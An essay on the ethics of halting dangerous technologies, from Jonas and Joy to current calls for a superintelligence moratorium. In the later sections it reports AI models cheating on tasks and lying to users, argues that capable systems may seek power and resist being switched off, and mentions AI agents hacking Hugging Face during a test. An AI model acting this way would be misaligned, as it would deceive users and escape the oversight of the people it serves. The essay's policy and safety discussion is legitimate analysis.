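# Halting Dangerous Technologies Before They Do Harm: The Ethics of Prevention and the Case for a Moratorium

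## What halting a technology before it does harm means

Halting a technology before it does harm means that researchers, companies or governments stop some part of the work on it while its worst effects are still only a prediction. Most technologies instead become safe through use. People build them, accidents happen, engineers work out what went wrong, and governments write rules to prevent a repeat. Current proposals for a halt concern engineered viruses, bacteria that nobody has yet built, and machines more intelligent than people. These proposals are controversial because a halt causes losses from the first day and, if it works, nobody ever sees the harm it prevented.

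### Learning from accidents

Commercial flying is the usual success story. The worldwide risk fell roughly fortyfold, from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to research that MIT News reported. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, offers a plausible explanation: aircraft designs are highly standardised, and the competent organisations that run them track small failures closely enough to learn from them before a large one occurs. By contrast, regulators cut pollution from cars only after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road, since advocates of control tend to lose the first round or two of the political fight.

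On the article's reading, even nuclear power fits the pattern, because its accidents left plenty of people alive to learn from them. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will probably kill some 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

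Days after Three Mile Island, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a principle from this experience in *Trial Without Error* (1979): "Without error there is no learning." He argued that requiring a guarantee against error before any trial would have stopped the steam engine, and that a society that tries fewer things also finds fewer faults and becomes less able to cope with surprises. He still wanted to balance anticipation with what he called resilience, the capacity to recover from the unexpected, and he was willing to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. A defender of halts can therefore accept most of his argument and still ask whether recovery is possible from every kind of error.

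*Social Control of Technological Risks* states that letting regulation lag behind a technology counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that the damage builds up gradually and people can undo it.

### Where learning from accidents fails

Learning from accidents is most clearly inadequate when there may be no recovery from the first one. In *Existential Risks*, the standard treatment of this case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) pointed out that people cannot manage existential catastrophes, events that kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic test, in 1945, which raised some concern beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk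 because people have to decide on what they know at the time, and no one would have survived to correct a mistake.

The definition has critics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field lacks precise definitions and struggles to accommodate people with different values. This criticism applies much more to the second half of the definition than to extinction, because what counts as a ruined future depends on what one hopes the future will hold. They also warn that exceptional measures against catastrophe can themselves be dangerous, which is an objection to any halt that requires force.

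Learning also fails when the harm spreads by itself. Unlike the fixed amount of radioactive material in a melting reactor, an escaped virus makes more of itself, so the size of the accident depends little on how much escaped, and shutting down the laboratory does not end it. In *On Genies and Bottles*, the philosopher David Koepsell (2009) illustrates the extreme with ice-nine, a form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is solid at room temperature and converts all the water it touches into more ice-nine. One release nearly ends life on Earth. Koepsell concludes that scientists would have a duty not to investigate such a thing beyond theory. Real self-spreading harms are usually less extreme, since epidemics end, but they fall on people who never agreed to take part in the trial.

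Some knowledge cannot be withdrawn. After a worldwide campaign had eradicated smallpox in nature by 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples. Officials debated for years whether to destroy them, which was at least physically possible. In a later case, Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work, and destroying the virus would not have withdrawn that knowledge. Other scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. The work was dual-use research, meaning that its results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain findings from open research of this kind, however dangerous.

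Preventive ethics is the view that those who make or fund a technology must act against its gravest possible harms before any has occurred. The term has had a more modest meaning in engineering. Harris (2008), in *The Good Engineer*, describes it as protecting the public from professional misconduct and harmful technology, mainly by listing what engineers must not do. *Startup Ethics*, a study of the conduct of scientists and engineers at the company Theranos, interprets "do no harm" more broadly, as also requiring them to try to prevent certain harms and to alert the people at risk.

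Research ethics developed by trial and error. The Nuremberg Code followed the experiments of Nazi doctors, and later American rules followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Those rules protect the subjects of an experiment. When Koepsell wrote, no regulator had to vet research for its possible effects on humanity as a whole, and he proposed treating all of humanity as a subject. He put the duty first on the individual scientist's conscience and second on institutions.

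### The Collingridge dilemma

Halting a technology before it does harm is difficult because someone must first say what the harm would be. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980, and it is now named after him. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

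Ignorance at the start is partly unavoidable. During basic research, nobody may know which devices will result, let alone how people will use them, and Brey (2012) notes in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that past speculation about future technology has often been badly wrong. The later loss of control has more to do with money and politics, because companies and workers come to depend on the technology and defend it. Genus and Stirling add several features that Collingridge thought made control harder, including long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs. Competition also makes control harder, because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

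Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised societies to keep several options open, to prefer many small units to a few large ones, and to choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. This advice makes trial and error easier, but it doesn't help against an error that leaves no chance to try again. He also advised against decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Taken literally, that would mean avoiding any technology that could destroy everything on its first full-scale use. However, he drew this rule from cases such as high-rise housing and the space shuttle, so it is a stretch to cite him in support of a moratorium on anything.

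The dilemma is also less severe because some hazards can be predicted early. Brey calls hazards generic when they arise whatever form the technology takes. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would leave radioactive waste, whatever the reactor's design. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that even a disruptive invention obeys familiar physics and chemistry, so many of its side effects are predictable.

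More surprisingly, the article finds control strongest in some of the cases where knowledge is weakest. When the danger comes from research itself, public agencies hold much of the money, and the scientists involved form small communities that can argue the matter out. The article gives three examples:

- Recombinant DNA experiments in the early 1970s, which joined genetic material from different organisms.
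- "Gain-of-function" studies, which sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among humans or other mammals.
- Particle colliders, which a few experts feared might set off a process that destroyed the Earth.

Biologists paused the DNA work, assessed it and resumed it, and no catastrophe followed. The collider experiments went ahead after an assessment, also without catastrophe. The article does not treat these outcomes as proof of good judgement, because they would have been the same if the scientists had taken an existential gamble and been lucky.

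### What a halt can cover, and for how long

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of work, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. People who argue about "stopping" a technology often have different kinds of work in mind.

| A halt on | What stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | Theory, and work with existing results | In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments |
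| Publishing | The experiment itself | The mousepox researchers could have kept their method out of the journals |
| Building | Work on parts and precursors | Biologists who warned of mirror bacteria in 2024 asked that nobody create them |
| Deploying | Manufacture and storage | The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Using | Possession | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war |

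An early halt forbids more than a late one, including work that might have produced cures or defences, but a late halt leaves everything ready for anyone who decides to take the last step. If the worry is knowledge that nobody can withdraw, a ban on use comes too late, and only restraint in research or publication can address the problem. Koepsell would leave theoretical inquiry almost entirely free, but he holds that scientists studying sufficiently deadly subjects have a duty at least not to spread what they find.

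Halts also differ in how long they last. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy used the term "relinquishment" for permanently giving up a technology or line of research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes close to this because it has no expiry date, although Koepsell cites evidence that the Soviet Union defied it and turned smallpox into a weapon. An open letter of March 2023 called for a fixed six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than the best at the time. The pause on recombinant DNA was conditional, lasting until the dangers had been assessed and laboratory rules tightened. The mildest form is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up, for example by capping the yearly growth of computing power used for training.

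These forms overlap. Governments can renew a six-month pause indefinitely, and a condition that no developer could ever satisfy is in effect a permanent ban.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens, mirror bacteria and superintelligence

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction, or use fission to set off a larger fusion explosion. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of a US–Soviet nuclear war between one in three and one in two. It is uncertain whether an all-out war would kill everyone, partly because its effects on the climate are uncertain. Making the weapons takes rare materials and large plants that outsiders can find.

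Engineered pathogens are viruses or microbes that people have altered, for instance to make them spread more easily or evade a vaccine. They could escape by accident, or someone could use them as weapons. The same methods also produce medicines and vaccines, and the work does not require industrial facilities like those that make material for nuclear bombs.

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread largely unchecked.

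Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom (2002) gives the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculator to do it, killing the person who asked. At a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, governments mandated a series of reports on the evidence about risks from advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the latest, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

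### Four positions

People who agree that some technologies could fail once and finally still disagree about what to do. Their answers fall roughly into four groups:

- Give such technologies up for good, as Joy proposed.
- Halt them until their makers have shown that they are safe.
- Keep going, but slow the dangerous work and speed up the protective work. This is differential technological development, which its advocates would pursue through funding and regulation, as Science|Business reported.
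- Go ahead, because delay also costs lives, through diseases left uncured and poverty left in place.

Much of the disagreement is about facts and methods more than values. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a mirror bacterium or a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, so people disagree about how to decide without one, including whether to follow the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against it. They also disagree about whether a halt by careful developers would only leave the technology to careless ones, what past halts show, and how much surveillance and coercion a new one would need. Researchers would also have to leave alone a problem they have trained for years to solve, and it is unclear how many would.

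## The case for giving up some technologies altogether

Much of the case for giving up a technology for good rests on two works. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. In 2000, Bill Joy named three technologies that he thought amounted to such a gamble.

### Jonas on why there must be people

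Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and fought in the British army before settling in New York. His argument started from a change in what people can do, which he had already described in a 1972 lecture included in his *Philosophical Essays*. Earlier ethics rested on the assumptions that people could do no lasting damage to nature and that an act's good or bad effects would show up soon and close by. A person could behave well by treating others decently and leave the long run to chance or providence. Modern technology had made these assumptions false. People could now damage the whole biosphere, and they could do far more than they could foresee the effects of. Jonas concluded that not knowing where a technology leads is a reason to hold back.

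Jonas then looked for a rule against ending humanity and found that Immanuel Kant's famous test for moral principles does not supply one. Under that test, a person must be able to will, without contradiction, that everybody act on the same principle. But a person can think without contradiction that humanity might end, or that people alive today might live well in ways that prevent later generations from existing. Jonas therefore proposed a new command, which in its simplest form reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to public policy because one person's private choices seldom have effects on that scale.

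It is harder to say why there ought to be people at all, since those who do not yet exist can hardly claim a right to be born. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas answered that the model for all responsibility is the care parents give a child without expecting anything in return. This only partly helps, since the child already exists. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) quotes his deeper argument that only human beings can bear responsibility, so their first responsibility is to ensure that human beings continue to exist, whether or not humanity's record deserves it.

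Jonas knew that this argument would not convince someone who doesn't think a world with responsibility in it is better than one without. He wrote that the duty's ultimate basis "can only be metaphysical", and *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) points to an endnote in which Jonas concedes that his basic axiom that having purposes is better than having none exploits a preference readers already have. This gap in the argument matters less in practice than in philosophy, because most people who oppose halting a technology also want humanity to survive.

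### Why the bad forecast comes first

Jonas called his method the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. People recognise what they would hate to lose sooner than they can say what they value, so he advised them to imagine a possible catastrophe and notice what they recoil from. As Dinneen explains, this involves a duty to work out what could happen and a duty to let oneself be moved by it. The second duty takes effort, because everyone fears their own violent death without any training, but hardly anyone feels much about the fate of strangers centuries from now. The imagined catastrophe need only be possible, because imagining it is meant to reveal a moral principle, and that principle does not depend on the catastrophe happening.

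Jonas also thought fear should play a role in decisions. When a well-grounded forecast of disaster competes with a hopeful forecast, he argued, people should act on the forecast of disaster, even if the hopeful one is equally well supported. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, defends this as a sensible way to bet and gives a medical example. One drug will relieve a patient's acne without curing it. Another has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. No decent doctor would prescribe the second drug, even though it would probably give the better result.

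A gamble is even harder to justify when humanity is at stake. Jonas thought every other obligation depends on people existing, so no ordinary gain could make up for human extinction. He concluded that nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

But one can imagine almost anything leading to catastrophe. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, the depression brings militarist regimes to power, and those regimes start a nuclear war. If every such story counted, the rule would forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them. Jonas excluded "mere fearful fantasies", but he also wanted to protect the *essence* of humanity, which could extend the rule to much of medicine and biology. Rendall instead treats extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities still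 count, and keeps the rule for a few dangers that have a well-understood cause, such as thermonuclear war. This avoids the absurd results, but the rule is no longer simple to apply, because someone has to decide which dangers are well enough understood, and people would argue over both mirror bacteria and superintelligence.

Jonas worried more about slow disasters than sudden ones. He expected plain fear to mostly keep governments out of nuclear war, but he feared what rising production, consumption and population would do to the planet. His remedy was austerity, and he considered whether it might take a benevolent tyranny, or even a "noble lie", to bring it about. Critics have accused him of authoritarianism for this. Dinneen replies that these passages themselves use the heuristics of fear, and are meant to frighten readers into changing willingly before someone forces them to. This reading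 is generous, and it doesn't explain how a free society would enforce the rule.

Strictly speaking, Jonas's rule forbids gambling on a dangerous technology, so it requires people to give up the technology for good only if they can never remove the danger.

### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Bill Joy was an unlikely person to call for an end to any kind of research, since he had helped to found the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recounts that his worry began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage about people who come to rely on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. The passage troubled Joy, who then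 found that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy still decided that the reasoning needed an answer.

Joy believed that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, so a single machine could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He feared that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release an engineered plague. On nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale, he quoted Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularized the subject. Drexler had described artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the "grey goo" problem. Joy also expected computers to be powerful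 enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and he thought it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species.

Self-copying is more dangerous when many people can do it, and Joy thought these technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. The newer technologies would not need large facilities or rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, and Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, through a series of small advances that each looked sensible.

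Joy also did not expect researchers to stop by themselves. The physicists at Los Alamos had been driven by fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that the United Nations, which did not yet exist, should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason a little strange and suspected that the project had too much momentum to stop, with the first test almost ready.

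Joy then considered two ways of living with the danger. One was to settle other planets, so that a disaster on Earth would not kill everyone. He objected that most people would stay behind, and that the danger might well follow those who left. The plan he discussed even relied on probes that copy themselves as they go from star to star.

The other was to build shields. Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself. He said only that shields against genetics and robotics would not be ready in time, and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is the most weakly argued part of his essay. Vaccines and air filters are shields against an engineered virus, and it is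 hard to see how a filter could be as dangerous as the virus. He might still have been right about the timing, since defenders have to protect everybody from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

With escape and defence ruled out, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He wanted to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaty that followed it. He made three practical proposals:

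- Verification like that for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, covering online activity as well as physical sites, with new protection for the trade secrets that companies would have to reveal.
- A strong code of conduct for scientists and engineers, resembling the Hippocratic oath.
- Whistleblowing by those same scientists and engineers when someone breaks the rules, even at high personal cost.

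Joy admitted that the nuclear case had been simpler. Bomb tests can be detected by their radioactivity, whereas commercial and military work in genetics look much alike. Verification gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work.

He never said exactly which technologies people should give up. He did not want to stop everything. He approved of golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, if its developers took proper care, and he thought that cutting the number of nuclear weapons to 100 would remove their threat of extinction. But a geneticist who agreed with the whole essay would still not have known which experiments to drop.

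### The replies

Some critics doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects well enough to decide whether to give it up. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) lists several technologies whose builders misjudged how they would be used. The US Defense Department's research agency built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying its contractors more computers. Radar was developed for war and ended up guiding airliners. Even in hindsight, people cannot agree whether cars have done more good than harm, so the essay recommends waiting until fears about a technology are based on more than imagination before acting on them.

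This objection is to Joy's opening claim that the dangers are visible in advance. Jonas had argued that our inability to foresee the dangers is a reason for restraint, and waiting for proof is unwise if the proof could be the catastrophe itself. The objection is stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one, because giving up a technology for good requires confidence that it will never turn out to be safe.

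Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agrees that the dangers are real and reports that he often ended up defending Joy against people who called the technologies impossible. But he objected to relinquishing the technologies because of those dangers, and above all to relinquishing whole fields. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because countless groups arrive at it by making things smaller for their own purposes. Medicine depends on physics, chemistry and computing, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and throw out the rest, a point for which Kurzweil, too, quoted Kaczynski. If governments banned a whole field, he expected the work to continue underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

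Kurzweil was willing to give up some narrowly defined technologies. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, was proposing that nanotechnologists stop building anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil also favoured a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for copying themselves. Under a design called the broadcast architecture, machines would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could stop them from multiplying by withholding the instructions. He acknowledged that this is impossible in ordinary biology, where every cell holds its own code. The design therefore would not protect against engineered viruses, which he expected to be possible much sooner than self-copying nanomachines.

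Kurzweil also disputed Joy's dismissal of shields, using computer viruses as his test case. Viruses copy themselves and alarmed people when they first appeared, but he argued that defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He also argued that people would work much harder against a replicator that could kill. Perhaps they would, but defenders learned to stop computer viruses by letting them spread and repairing the damage afterwards, and that method fails when the first outbreak could be too destructive to recover from.

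The philosopher Max More gave the harshest reply in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Joy hoped that humanity might agree "as a species" on what to give up. More's practical objection was that six billion people would not agree, and that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are relatively easy to detect. He argued that if only the responsible countries held back, they would weaken themselves against the others, so open societies should speed up and work on defences.

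He added that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", and he planned a separate response on authoritarian control. Kurzweil did not make this charge in his reply that year, and he accepted computer-assisted police surveillance as part of the answer, so even narrow relinquishment would mean some loss of privacy.

More's ethical objection goes deeper, because it would apply to Jonas as well. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and might win eternal bliss. Giving up these technologies would be a large sacrifice, he argued, when billions of people suffer from diseases that they might cure. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he did not think it would necessarily be right, because he valued knowledge and growth above "mere survival". Jonas put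 survival first, since nothing can be worth pursuing unless somebody is alive. More's point about the sacrifice is strong, but his ranking of values is hard to accept if the growth he has in mind could end in human extinction.

### How Joy's forecasts have held up

In 2000, Joy thought that a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years. Nobody has built one. Molecular electronics also did not become the enormously lucrative business he expected by 2010. Kurzweil, usually the bolder forecaster, was more cautious about self-replicating nanomachines, which he put at least one decade away and probably more than two.

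Drexler had revised his own fear well before the deadline. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nanotechnology does not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make products, including parts for more factories, without being able to move about or feed on anything in nature. Someone might still build grey goo on purpose, but it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to try. They were more concerned about ordinary weapons made with the same tools, but still recommended banning anything that resembled a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

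In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas argued that it is unjust to mock prophets of doom when the disaster does not arrive, because they speak up in order to prevent it. That is fair if the warning helped to prevent the disaster, but there is little sign that it did in the case of grey goo. The machines proved far harder to make than Joy supposed, and no laboratory came close enough to making them to have to hold back.

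The episode supports Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment. A ban on free-living replicators would have sacrificed almost nothing, since nobody had a use for them. A ban on all nanotechnology, if anyone had managed to enforce it, might have prevented useful things unrelated to grey goo, such as the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. The underlying fear persists in biology, though. Drexler's picture of artificial bacteria that outcompete real ones resembles what biologists now say about mirror bacteria. Less than a year after Joy's essay, the Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus deadlier.

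Joy's date for human-level machines looks much more accurate than his date for assemblers. In 2000 MIT Technology Review said that no research in prospect would lead to intelligent machines, and Max More remarked that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is still uncertain whether they will match people at everything, including physical work, by 2030. Joy was also picturing robots, but most of the progress has been in software that runs in data centres, and there is no sign yet of a robot species.

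Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough to build a dangerous technology also fits AI badly, because training a frontier system takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In this respect AI is more like the nuclear weapons of 1945 than he expected, and a ban would be easier to check. The resemblance weakens once training is over, since the finished system is a set of files that a thief can copy.

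Narrow relinquishment also needs a boundary that researchers can recognise when they reach it. Rules against machines that copy themselves in the wild and against creating a living mirror-image cell both have one. It is much harder to find one for superintelligence, because developers would get there, if at all, by gradually improving ordinary, useful systems, and nobody can say beforehand which improvement to give up.

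## The case for a halt until safety is shown

People who want to halt work on superintelligence until someone shows it is safe do not need to know which improvement would be dangerous. They would stop everything that leads towards superintelligence and make developers justify going further. Unlike relinquishment, this halt would end once developers met a stated condition.

### The burden of proof

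Companies can usually sell a new product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, but drug companies have to satisfy a regulator first. The choice between these rules matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side with the burden of proof loses if neither side can prove its case. Nobody can now prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be deadly, so whoever has the burden of proof largely determines whether the work goes ahead.

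Supporters of a halt put the burden of proving safety on developers because allowing a dangerous technology is a much worse mistake than halting a safe one. Governments that halt a safe technology lose some years of its benefits and can then restart it, but they can't undo the harm from allowing one that kills everyone. Opponents reply that delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for a cure.

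At least one leading developer accepts the principle. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for common international standards for assessing risk, but standards are much weaker than an outside body with the power to refuse permission. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for such a body in *Statement* (2026). He wants every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee safety both before they develop a system and before they release it.

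The comparison with drugs has a weak point. A drug company gets its evidence by testing the drug on a few volunteers at a time, but there may be no way to test a superintelligence on such a small scale.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, made the starkest case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument has three main premises:

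1. Developers can neither choose an AI system's goals nor inspect them.
2. Whatever its goals are, a capable system will find power useful for reaching them.
3. The first failure of a system powerful enough to overcome humanity will also be the last.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, sets out the technical grounds for the first premise. It explains that an AI system's behaviour comes from an automated training process, which adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. Researchers can sometimes link patterns in the weights to particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can write a goal into the weights or say with certainty how the system will act in a situation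 unlike its training. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden material and stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users.

This is good evidence that developers cannot reliably control their systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would end up with goals that leave no room for people. Today's systems mostly do what their users ask.

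The second premise is that some means are useful for almost any goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with most projects, and a system can't pursue its goal if someone switches it off. An AI might therefore kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of its work, as in Bostrom's example of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. The premise applies less to a system with modest or short-lived aims, but developers are training systems to pursue goals through long tasks, so the trend is toward what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

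The third premise is the strongest support for a halt because, if it is true, people cannot rely on learning from accidents. Some failures have been survivable. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running, and people were able to investigate and respond. An optimist can expect many more such warnings before anything worse happens. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the critical step is from systems that could not defeat humanity to systems that could, and that nobody can rehearse it. A safety method would have to work the first time on a system more capable than any its inventors had tested it on.

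The claim in the book's title, that extinction is nearly certain, follows only if all three premises hold in a strong form. Weaker forms of the premises (control is unreliable, many goals favour seeking power, some failures would be final) together still imply a serious danger.

### Why odds of one in ten would be enough

Many supporters of a halt think catastrophe is far from certain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they collect estimates around that figure. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That year Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something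 going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%.

A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Lowering that chance by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The potentially fatal acne drug in Rendall's example carries the same 10% odds.

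These percentages are opinions, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. Most survey respondents gave a figure below 10%. Still, someone who thought the figure was 2% would face the same kind of argument with smaller numbers.

The arithmetic supports a halt only if the halt reduces the danger. If developers stopped for ten years and started again knowing no more than before, everyone would have had ten more years before facing the same risk. This is why a halt should end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. The 2023 pause letter called for a fixed period of six months.

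Some people support a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment, war between states that fear falling behind, and the concentration of power in a few hands. These worries attract supporters who do not expect machines to take over, but supporters with different worries may later disagree about when the danger has passed.

### The superintelligence statement and its supporters

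On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the best-known call for a conditional halt, a one-sentence statement that Bloomberg covered the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.

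The signatories are unusually mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, alongside right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates.

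The signatories do not all agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions can be right while no developer can meet the requirement.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because a person can want both regulation and a race.

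Support has grown since then. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015. In March 2026 American trade unions, Christian groups and progressive campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its text, printed in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the prohibition with a small change. Scientists would have to agree that developers *can* build superintelligence safely, not that they *will*, as the original required. The new condition is easier to meet because a safe method may exist without every company using it.

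Some later appeals ask for less than a halt. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular YouTube creators, asks for a global slowdown. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but found them insufficient, and demanded a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

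Others went further than the 2025 statement. The headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* refers to a moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, so the call covers what companies are building now. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, joined the call, as reported in its *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

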